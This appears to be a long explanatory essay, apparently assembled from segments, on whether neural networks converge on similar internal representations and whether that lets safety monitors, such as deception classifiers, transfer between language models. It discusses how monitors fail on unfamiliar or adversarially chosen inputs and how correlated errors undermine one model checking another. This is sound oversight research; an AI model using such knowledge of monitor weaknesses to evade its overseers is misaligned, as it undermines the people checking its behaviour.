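Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that workmen marked thermometers by their own private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers later agreed on fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the space between them into equal parts. But thermometers with different liquids still disagreed between the fixed points, as figures from Chang's book in the NYU notes show:

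| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

No simple experiment could show which thermometer was right, because testing whether mercury expands evenly with temperature already requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

Identical representations have a similarity score of 1, and the shuffling test now sets the score of unrelated ones at 0. But nobody knows whether two networks that score 0.32 are twice as alike as two that score 0.16. Gröger and colleagues themselves note that representational similarity has "no ground-truth scale".

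In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare kinds of thermometer without a theory. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another instead of asking which thermometer was true. He reasoned that a body can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of one kind should give the same reading even if details of their construction vary. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. Air was therefore the better choice, although, according to the NYU notes, Regnault had tested it only up to about 340 °C and had not shown that it expands evenly.

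We can test similarity scores the same way, by changing details that shouldn't matter. Neighbour overlap does fairly well if the number of neighbours is a fixed share of the pool. When Shi and colleagues kept that share constant, the typical overlap for 100 neighbours was within 4 per cent of the overlap for ten, although with a single neighbour it differed by up to 19 per cent. CKA does worse because its trend can depend on how researchers choose the layers. Both scores failed when Shi and colleagues stopped clipping extreme values in BLOOMZ. Neighbour overlap at a fixed share is probably the field's closest equivalent to Regnault's air thermometer, but it is not yet as trustworthy.

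Thermometry gained a theory soon afterwards, when William Thomson developed the temperature scale based on Carnot's ideal engine between 1848 and 1854. He and Joule then measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, which let them calculate the error of an air thermometer. The error was small, so Regnault's choice of the air thermometer had been a good one. If a theory of convergence specified exactly which relations between inputs two networks should share, researchers could similarly calculate the error of similarity scores.

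### How near is this to Kepler's third law?

Convergence is far less precise than Kepler's third law. Kepler's exponent is the same for the planets and for Jupiter's moons, but the rate at which neighbour overlap falls as the pool grows is different for each kind of network pair. The third law is off by 0.05 per cent for Jupiter, while a vision network and a language model typically share one or two neighbours out of ten, and their distances to those shared neighbours differ by 15 to 20 per cent. Convergence is more like the pattern astronomers had known since Copernicus, that planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. That pattern is real, but it is not enough to calculate a planet's period.

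Defenders of convergence can accept all of this and reply that a coarse regularity is still a regularity. Regnault's contemporaries did plenty of good physics and engineering with slightly inaccurate thermometers. After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language networks that You and colleagues tested still shared more neighbours than chance would predict. One network in each pair had learned mainly from pictures and the other from text, so there was no obvious reason to expect this overlap. The critics don't deny it. Koepke and colleagues accept that vision and language networks share broad categories, and Gröger and colleagues present their own hypothesis as a refinement of the original.

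The defenders could add that comparing vision with language is an unusually hard test. Moving a safety monitor from one language model to another requires only that language models agree, and networks of the same kind still shared a third or more of their neighbours in pools of millions. This is a good point, but Usama and Chang's results with untrained models weaken it, because some of that agreement may come from shared design rather than shared concepts. Researchers could find out how much by repeating the large-pool measurement with untrained language models.

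Coarse agreement may be enough to find the part of a network that represents animals, but a monitor for deception has to distinguish lying from closely related things like tact, fiction and honest mistakes. An overlap averaged over a thousand Wikipedia pictures provides almost no evidence about whether two networks make those distinctions in the same way.

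## Does convergence hold on unfamiliar or deliberately chosen inputs?

Researchers have mostly measured convergence on ordinary photographs, captions and sentences, which resemble the networks' training data. A safety monitor must also work on unforeseen inputs and on inputs designed to evade it. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes mainly from language models, and the evidence on deliberately chosen inputs comes mainly from image classifiers.

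### From sentences to nonsense

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the distance between its representations of every pair of sentences and ranked the pairs from closest to farthest. Their similarity score is the correlation between two models' rankings, so it is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

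In one experiment, both models read the same text, which looked less and less like language. Agreement was highest on natural sentences and fell as Wu and Khosla removed meaning and structure:

| Text | What is left | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | All the structure, most of the meaning | about 0.48 |
| Lists of real words in random order | Word meanings | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented words for all the main words | Structure | 0.34 |
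| Lists of invented words in random order | Neither | 0.31 |

A sentence of the third kind might be "The plone is wirbling a tunch."

This gradual decline is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on convergence slightly beyond the tested range. But invented words have no meaning, so the remaining 0.31 presumably reflects things like length and spelling, and Wu and Khosla accept that shared geometry is not the same as shared interpretation. They did not test untrained models. Since Usama and Chang found that untrained models resemble one another more than trained ones do, some of the agreement on invented words may not come from learning.

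Agreement also depends on how often a word occurs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, share more neighbours for common English words than for rare ones. They attribute this to the limited number of examples from which a network learns each word. The error in a word's representation shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the error. They expect hardly any agreement far outside the training data. The 0.31 for invented words seems to contradict this, although those words followed English spelling patterns and may not have been very far from the training data.

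If agreement falls on unfamiliar inputs, developers can use disagreement as a warning, and some detectors of unfamiliar inputs already work this way. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that when networks of one design represent an image differently from one another, networks of very different designs tend to do so too. A developer might therefore find many of the troublesome inputs by comparing a few networks. Such a comparison would miss inputs that all the networks misrepresent in the same way.

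### Which differences in meaning do models share?

Wu and Khosla also checked whether models agree on small differences as well as on large ones. With 10,000 sentences from the web, the correlation over all pairs was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in either model, and to about 0.31 when they used the nearest 2,000.

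This result and Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that convergence is limited to local neighbourhoods can both be true, although they look like opposites. Gröger and colleagues counted shared neighbours and asked whether agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked whether models put distances in the same order. Two models can give a sentence many of the same neighbours but differ on which is closest. Some of the fall to 0.10 is probably also statistical, because the distances between close neighbours are nearly equal and small errors can easily change their order.

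Sentences with similar meanings did not always lower the correlation. Within groups of 50 paraphrases of one sentence, the correlation was 0.50, about the same as for unrelated sentences. Within groups that shared a grammatical form but not a meaning, it was only 0.33.

Wu and Khosla tested what the agreement depends on by altering the sentences given to one of two models. They correlated the first model's distance between two original sentences with the second model's distance between one of those sentences and an altered version of the other. The correlation should fall if the alteration changes something that the agreement depends on.

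Paraphrasing sentences lowered the correlation between models only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22, so the models share more than a sensitivity to vocabulary. Changing what sentences affirm or deny, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" hardly changed it.

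The models may still represent who advised whom, since a small difference of this kind could have little effect on distances between unrelated sentences. But in that case a high similarity score is no evidence that two models represent it in the same way. A monitor would need this kind of distinction to tell an assistant that deceives a user from a user who deceives an assistant. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because going from "a person" to "nobody" changes the words as well as the logic, whereas swapping the president and the doctor keeps the same words. However, the effect of the logical changes grew through the middle layers, which suggests that vocabulary does not fully explain it.

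### Moving a classifier from one model to another

Many monitors are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Suppose a linear map connects two models, so that weighted sums of the numbers in one approximately give the numbers in the other. A developer could then move a monitor between them without retraining it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested whether such a map still works on text unlike the text used to fit it:

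1. They trained a classifier on one model's representations of a labelled dataset.
2. They fitted a linear map from a second model's representations to the first model's, using text from Wikipedia and film reviews.
3. They ran the labelled dataset through the second model, applied the map, and gave the result to the unchanged classifier.

These are the percentages of correct answers for three pairs of models:

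| Task | Guessing | Classifier on its own model | Map from unrelated text | Same map, with 128 task examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 25 | 92–93 | 71–86 | 88–89 |
| Type of encyclopaedia entry (DBpedia) | 7 | 99 | 54–80 | 94–97 |
| Type of answer a question asks for (TREC) | 17 | 95–97 | 58–66 | 81–87 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 33 | 62–78 | 45–64 | 49–73 |

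The map beat guessing on every task, although it came from unrelated text. This is good evidence that the relation between two models is partly independent of the data, but the relation is much weaker than tests on familiar text suggest. When Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on a task's own training data, the classifier lost at most 6 percentage points on the four datasets they tried. With a map from unrelated text, it lost more than 30 on TREC. Results were also poor on DBpedia, whose entries come from Wikipedia, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the losses.

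The last column is probably the most useful for someone who wants to use convergence now. A few relevant examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the user has to know in advance which examples will be relevant.

Gorbett and Jana also combined two models. They mapped the internal numbers of Qwen, a Chinese model, to those of Meta's Llama and used Llama's output stage to produce text. The combination answered 70 of 100 exam questions correctly when they used Qwen's last layer, and none when they used layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They conclude that the two models share an output format but not necessarily any reasoning. The test may understate how similar the middle layers are, since a model's output stage is made to read only its last layer. Usama and Chang used CKA and found that models were more alike in their earlier layers.

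### Images that only a network would call a cat

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all points that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and gradually adjusting it until the network's confidence passed 90 per cent.

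To measure how many dimensions the set has, they calculated the participation ratio of the samples:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

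The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary classifier and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The paper also uses a nearest-neighbour method, which gives about 20 dimensions for photographs and 500 or more for the classifier's set. The classifier thus labels as cats images that vary in almost every possible way, most of which look like coloured static to people. The problem extends beyond small classifiers to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP's sets had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, and they were about as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

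The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between networks and people. People recognise a cat in a slightly grainy photograph, and grain can vary in thousands of directions, so the set of images that people would call cats must have more dimensions than a collection of clean photographs. Some difference remains, because people don't see cats in static.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why small changes to an image can fool a network. The argument runs as follows:

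1. Choose two random points in a space with D dimensions, where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. The expected squared difference in each coordinate is 1/6, so the expected squared distance is D/6. For D = 3,072 this is 512.
2. Replace one of the points with a flat shape that extends in d of the dimensions. To get from the other point to a large enough shape, one has to cover only the distance in the remaining D − d dimensions, and the expected squared distance is about (D − d)/6.
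3. If d is 10, this is about 510. If d is 3,060, it is only 2. A shape of limited size adds something to this, and in simulations the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.
4. So if a network's set of cats has nearly all the dimensions, every picture of a dog is close to some image that the network calls a cat.

The simplified model shows the right trend, but its distances are too large to explain real attacks. The standard test on these images lets an attacker change each number by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The squared length of such a change is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, far less than 50. When Salvatore and colleagues measured how far they had to move from random noise before a network became confident, the squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and approached zero for those with the most. Distances from real photographs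 were slightly shorter.

They tested the idea on 18 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the percentage of images a network still classifies correctly when a standard set of attacks alters them. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them to have fewer. Even the most robust had sets with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs. In a few of the most robust networks, the classes with the fewest dimensions gave samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

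This is a correlation, so training for robustness may reduce the number of dimensions without that reduction protecting the network. One network reached 43 per cent robust accuracy while its sets still had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions. The correlation does fit the geometric argument, which researchers could test further by training networks specifically to have smaller sets.

### Mistakes that look sensible

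Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a classifier several versions of each image at once, at different resolutions and with random shifts and noise, to imitate how human eyes constantly make small movements and see most of a scene blurred. They also combined the predictions of several layers, because an attack that changes a network's final answer often affects its middle layers less. Image changes that made the resulting classifier choose a wrong class tended to look like that class rather than like noise. They hypothesised that a network whose mistakes look sensible to people will also be hard to attack.

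In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing two altered images to a lecture audience. A classifier had labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same wrong labels. Fort argues that such cases shouldn't count against a classifier, because the picture really has come to look like something else. The demonstration was informal, with only two images and a short list of labels.

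Outside tests did not support the hypothesis. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the classifier with methods adapted to it, after correcting an error that Fort had found in their first attempt. Robust accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Some of the successful changes looked sensible to people and others did not, so mistakes that people can understand are poor evidence of robustness.

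Fort and Lakshminarayanan distinguish agreement with people in most cases from agreement in all cases. Ordinary tests can establish the first, but probing the second requires searching for exceptions. Similarity scores are averages over ordinary inputs, so they are evidence only about agreement in most cases.

### Do robust networks converge?

Perhaps networks that resist attack are the ones that converge. Developers usually make a network robust by training it on images altered to fool it, which should discourage it from relying on patterns that people can't see. In "If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All" (2022), Haydn Jones and colleagues found that robust image classifiers had much more similar representations than ordinary ones.

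*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures on three image collections. On ImageNet, which Jones and colleagues had used, all four measures showed representations becoming more alike as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap showed a clear trend.

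They also found that robust networks chose the same label for ordinary ImageNet photographs less often than ordinary networks did. This may be partly because robust networks make more mistakes, and networks that are wrong more often have more ways to differ. The ordinary networks were right on 70 to 78 per cent of the images and the most robust on 53 to 70 per cent. Relative to the lowest and highest agreement possible at those accuracies, the robust networks agreed more than the ordinary ones, though Klabunde and colleagues consider the lowest possible value unrealistic.

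They traced much of the disagreement to the last step, in which a network turns its representation into a label. When they replaced and retrained this step in the robust networks, the networks agreed more often than ordinary ones, but became less accurate and lost some robustness. So the representations had enough in common to support similar answers, but the original networks used them differently.

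A developer who looked only at similarity scores would have had almost no indication of which images two robust networks answered differently. Three of the four measures gave higher similarity for the images on which the networks disagreed. The fourth, neighbour overlap, was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

### Agreement with people and with the facts

Networks can agree with one another on an answer that people can see is false, and they can also make the same mistake as people. In Fort's demonstration, the classifier and the audience both mistook a house for a road. More often, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan note, an attack that fools one network also fools other networks but not people.

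Networks may agree because they were fitted to the same human data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, a 2025 study, compared the distances that different vision networks put between pictures of objects and found correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.5. The networks became much more alike after the study adjusted each one's representations to fit human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. Someone who saw only the adjusted networks might think they had learned the same structure independently.

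Language models also share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose those more often, so shared mistakes don't necessarily mean that the models share a false picture of the world.

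Shared mistakes make a majority vote less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the fraction that both accept is

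p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims. Both will accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, 3.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.28, and 10 per cent if the correlation is 1.

Across 15 models and five datasets, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false in the worst case. Simple classifiers were also trained to judge the claims from the models' internal numbers, as many proposed monitors would. This reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those in the models' written answers.

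Choosing two models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. With one type of internal classifier, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but that share fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A developer who wants a second model to check the first would therefore probably gain more from a more accurate model than from one from a different family.

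People can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so two models that accept both claims must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, there is no contradiction to find. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two models accept. Given one true and one false claim that both models accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar datasets, and about 65 per cent of the time on datasets it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

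## What would the existing theories of convergence guarantee?

A theory of convergence could show on which untested inputs two networks will agree, and researchers have proposed several. They have an advantage over earlier scientists such as Newton, who had to work out the law of gravity from the motions of the planets. Engineers wrote the rule that trains a neural network, so researchers know it exactly.

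### Known equations, unknown consequences

Training repeats one step. For each parameter, a computer calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if the parameter rose slightly. It then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − η × slope

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a tiny network has one parameter w and predicts w × x. With w = 1, x = 2 and a right answer of 6, it predicts 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so with η = 0.05 the parameter rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 5.76. A large language model does this with billions of parameters at once, many thousands of times.

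Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every number at every step. They see complexity as the obstacle, because the parameters affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data. Boltzmann faced much the same problem with molecules.

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour, rather than one that sets rigorous limits on the worst case. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on an internet forum, doubts that such a theory would be much use. It argues that this research has so far mostly explained things that people already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as networks grow, and people can also get those from experiments or very simple models. The review adds that the theory offers no hope of finding out which algorithm a particular network has learned, or of auditing that network.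 This is a serious gap for safety, because someone who installs a monitor needs to know about one specific network rather than the average one.

One commenter replied that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about language models, the answer probably lies in the data. The reviewer answered that the learner must matter too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. The commenter also compared networks to materials. Many substances behave alike as gases, but the load at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. Similarly, two networks' concepts of an animal might be alike, while their concepts of deception depend on details of each network. A theory of convergence would have to distinguish these cases.

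### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. The world is a series of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. A network receives pairs of pictures and must judge whether they come from nearby moments or from random ones. This is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell related pairs from unrelated ones. The argument runs:

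1. To judge well, the network must learn how much more often two pictures occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI).
2. With enough data, the best representation is one in which the inner product of two pictures' lists equals their PMI plus a constant. (To get an inner product, one multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results.)
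3. Each picture and each caption belongs to exactly one event, so two captions have the same PMI as the two matching pictures.
4. A network trained only on captions therefore arrives at the same inner products, and so at the same distances.

Suppose beaches and the sea each make up 10 per cent of events. By chance they would form 1 per cent of nearby pairs. If they form 5 per cent instead, their PMI is ln 5, or 1.6. If beaches and equally common snow scenes form only 0.1 per cent, their PMI is −2.3. Both networks should then place beaches near the sea and far from snow.

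Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images. The result roughly matched both the arrangement that language models learn from text and the one that people perceive.

Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the third step fails outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues suggest that two networks should then match only to the extent that their inputs share information. Longer captions do increase the overlap, as this predicts, though Koepke and colleagues found that the gains soon stopped.

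Bangachev and colleagues raise other objections. A table of PMI values for billions of inputs is enormous, while the networks they discuss use at most 4,096 numbers per input. The inner products could match the table only if its structure were much simpler than its size suggests, and they know of no evidence that it is. Many contrastive systems adjust a setting called the temperature during training, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear why the argument should apply to language models, which mostly learn by predicting the next token.

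Even ideal contrastive learners can disagree about distances, as Shi and colleagues proved. They compared two common training objectives in a simplified world like the one above. If a learner with one objective arrives at a squared distance D between two inputs, a learner with the other arrives at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so with enough data the two learners agree on every neighbour but not on the overall geometry. Measurements of real networks show a weaker version of this pattern. But vision and language networks typically share only one or two neighbours out of ten, which this theorem does not explain, and Shi and colleagues report that trained networks outside its assumptions contradicted several predictions.

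### A proof for linear networks

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives the strongest result, explaining a theorem first stated in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The theorem concerns deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums. After training, every layer of one such network has the same geometry as every layer of another, apart from rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the two networks have different widths and depths and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, as long as the transformations are linear and reversible.

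Representational convergence is surprising because the task doesn't require it. Suppose a layer places "dog" at (0, 0), "wolf" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 2). A second network could multiply the first coordinate by 10 in this layer and divide it by 10 in the next. Its final outputs would be identical, but the nearest neighbour of "dog" would now be "cat". Infinitely many changes like this are possible, so almost all perfect solutions represent the inputs differently from one another.

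Training chooses among them because of a side effect. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few random examples at a time and takes steps of a definite size. Among solutions with equal loss, this method favours those with small slopes on individual examples. Stretching one layer by a factor s divides the squared slopes there by s² and multiplies those in the next layer by s². If the squared slopes were 16 and 1, their total after stretching would be

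16/s² + s²

This is lowest at s = 2, where both terms are 4. There is only one best balance. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the balanced representation depends on the relation to be learned and on the noise in the answers, but not on the network's size or on how its inputs were scrambled.

Their proof also shows at least six ways to lose the agreement:

| Change | Why the representations then differ |
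|---|---|
| Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters | It balances the layers in another way, which depends on how the inputs were scrambled |
| Infinitely small training steps | The side effect vanishes, and differences from the random start remain |
| Transforming the right answers differently for each network | The balance depends on the answers |
| Training that stalls before the best solution | The network has learned only part of the relation |
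| Features that only one network's data contain | Each network learns its own extra features |
| A shared solution where the loss curves too sharply | Training with steps of a definite size can't settle there |

Newton's theory similarly gave astronomers a list of conditions under which Kepler's laws would fail. But the conditions for convergence interact. Shi and colleagues proved that weight decay makes separate training runs of a related linear network agree, which seems to contradict Ziyin and Chuang's result. However, Shi and colleagues' two runs learn from the same kind of data, while Ziyin and Chuang give each network its own version of the inputs. A developer therefore can't tell whether weight decay helps or hurts convergence without knowing what else differs between the networks.

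Real networks behave differently from this one. Bangachev and colleagues call the linear set-up too simplistic, because a single layer could compute the same function as the whole network. Under the theorem, every layer matches, but Usama and Chang found that trained language models are strongly similar in the early layers and much less so in the later ones. Ziyin and Chuang describe an extension to non-linear networks as a crucial next step.

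Huh and colleagues had suggested that networks converge because they have more tasks, more capacity or a preference for simple solutions. The proof uses none of these causes, and the agreement comes from the training method. If real networks also agree because of how they are trained, a new training method could end the agreement even if both networks still modelled the world accurately.

### Recovering the causes of the data

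Another group of theorems concerns the hidden factors behind the data. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, describes an imaginary program that draws pictures from factors such as the type of object, its colour and its position. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which someone who sees only the pictures can recover the factors. Some differences in how the factors are described don't count, such as whether a colour is given by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness.

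Two networks converge if each recovers the true factors up to a linear map, meaning that its numbers are weighted sums of those factors. Undoing the first network's map and applying the second's then gives a linear map from one network to the other. Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that ordinary classifiers recover the factors this way if the factors produce the data as the theorem assumes, and confirmed it on simulated data that met the assumptions.

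Gorbett and Jana used this kind of map to move classifiers between language models. Such a map doesn't imply high neighbour overlap, because a linear map can stretch one direction more than another, as in the example with the dog and the wolf.

The assumptions are strong. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to match altered copies of the same photograph. Its theorem assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the alterations affect all of them equally. The second assumption is unrealistic, because cropping a photograph can move an object a long way without changing its colour. Reizinger and colleagues add that most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and perfectly completed training, and that current theories mostly cover only inputs like the training data. A few recent theorems extend to new kinds of input. Experiments can overstate progress on such inputs.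 In some studies, networks trained on larger datasets seemed to handle unfamiliar images better only because those datasets included images of that kind.

It matters whether training is perfectly completed. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can make almost identical predictions, by the usual measure of average difference, and still have entirely dissimilar representations. Some networks trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 performed about equally well despite having dissimilar representations. The paper also defines a stricter measure of closeness that guarantees similar representations, up to a linear map. So equally good test results don't show that a monitor will work on both models, but a developer might learn more from a stricter comparison of their predictions.

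### Common attributes with different weights

Bangachev and colleagues build their own theory from attributes. An apple, for example, is a fruit, is round, tastes sweet and grows on a tree. They assume that each network has a direction for each attribute, and represents an object roughly by adding up the directions of its attributes:

representation = sum of (weight × direction) + error

Every network uses the same attributes for the same object. The weights, the directions and the error differ from one network to another.

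Suppose every object has four attributes with equal weights, all the directions are at right angles, and every list has length 1. Without errors, the inner product of two objects is the fraction of attributes they share, which is 0.75 for three shared attributes and 0.25 for one. In a real network, the directions aren't quite at right angles and learning is imperfect. If these errors shift the inner product by at most 0.2, a pair with three shared attributes will score at least 0.55, and a pair with one will score at most 0.45, so every such network will put the first pair closer together. If the errors can shift it by 0.3, some networks may reverse the order.

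A more general theorem shows that when the errors are small enough, objects that share many attributes are close together in every network. The exact distances can still differ, since one network may give colour more weight than another does. This would explain why networks agree more on which objects are neighbours than on overall geometry.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large set (16,384 here). For most pairs of models, the neighbours overlapped more when the researchers compared these features instead of the original representations. The gain was clearest between vision and language models. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest today.

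One practical advantage of the theory is that its error term grows as a word becomes rarer, so researchers could in principle estimate how rare a word can be before its neighbours become unreliable. Its main weakness is that it assumes a common set of attributes, which is a large part of what needs explaining. Two networks would share a concept of deception if deception were one of the common attributes, but the theory can't be used to find out whether it is.

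### A variable that either part reveals

Wentworth and Lorell make no assumptions about neural networks. Their theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain their observations with hidden variables of their own. A natural latent over two parts of the world, such as the temperature of a gas, must meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
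- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

For example, suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. Two people each take several readings of it with a meter that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, at random. Alice's variable is the position of the switch. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the position, the first person's readings don't help you predict the second's. Redundancy holds only approximately. The uncertainty about the switch starts at 1 bit and would be 0 for someone who was sure of its position.

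| Readings per person | Bits of uncertainty left by one person's readings | Most that can be left by Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The last column comes from the theorem, which lets Bob use any variable that accounts for the connection between the two sets of readings, however strange it seems to Alice. Someone who knows Bob's variable can then work out Alice's with at most twice the uncertainty in the middle column. This guarantee is almost worthless with one reading each, since 0.94 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty may remain, but with nine readings each, Bob's variable almost completely determines Alice's.

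Both sets of readings reveal the position of the switch, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they have in common, so it must contain the position too. The theorem also works in the other direction. Bob could use either person's whole list of readings as his variable. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her variable can be recovered from each list on its own, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

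Before the theorem applies, Alice and Bob must already agree on several things:

1. They divide what they observe into the same parts.
2. They give the same probabilities to what they will observe in those parts.
3. Each has hidden variables that account for all of the dependence between the parts.

The second requirement is hard for a person and a network to meet. A network that predicts some part of the world much better than people do assigns different probabilities there than they do, so the guarantee would not cover that part.

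Many systems have no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are related, but no fact that could be learned from either height alone would explain the whole relation. Redundancy may also be the harder condition for deception to satisfy, because a successful liar leaves few traces in the rest of the situation.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument, not a proof, that networks will learn natural latents. They argue that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence, so a system with limited room should tend to use it. The theorem also doesn't show where to find Alice's concept in Bob's variables, which may contain it in a form that is very hard to find in a network with billions of parameters.

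### Limits, new conditions and attack

The theories can be compared by the three guarantees that people sought from theories in earlier sciences:

| Theory | Where does agreement stop? | Does it cover new kinds of input? | Does it cover inputs that an attacker chooses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learners | Where the two networks' data contain different information | Only if things still occur together equally often | No |
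| Deep linear networks | When any of six or more conditions fails | Yes | Yes, if both networks receive matching versions |
| Identifiability | Where the assumptions about hidden factors fail | Usually not | Only inputs that the assumed factors could produce |
| Linear structure | Where errors become too large, as with rare words | Only while errors stay small | No |
| Natural latents | Where mediation or redundancy fails, measured in bits | Only while both agents give the same probabilities | No |

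The theory of deep linear networks gives the strongest guarantee, but only because these networks are linear. If two linear functions agree on enough different inputs, they must agree on all inputs, so an attacker cannot find one where they differ. The non-linear steps in real networks make them far more capable, but also allow two networks to agree on ordinary photographs and disagree on altered ones.

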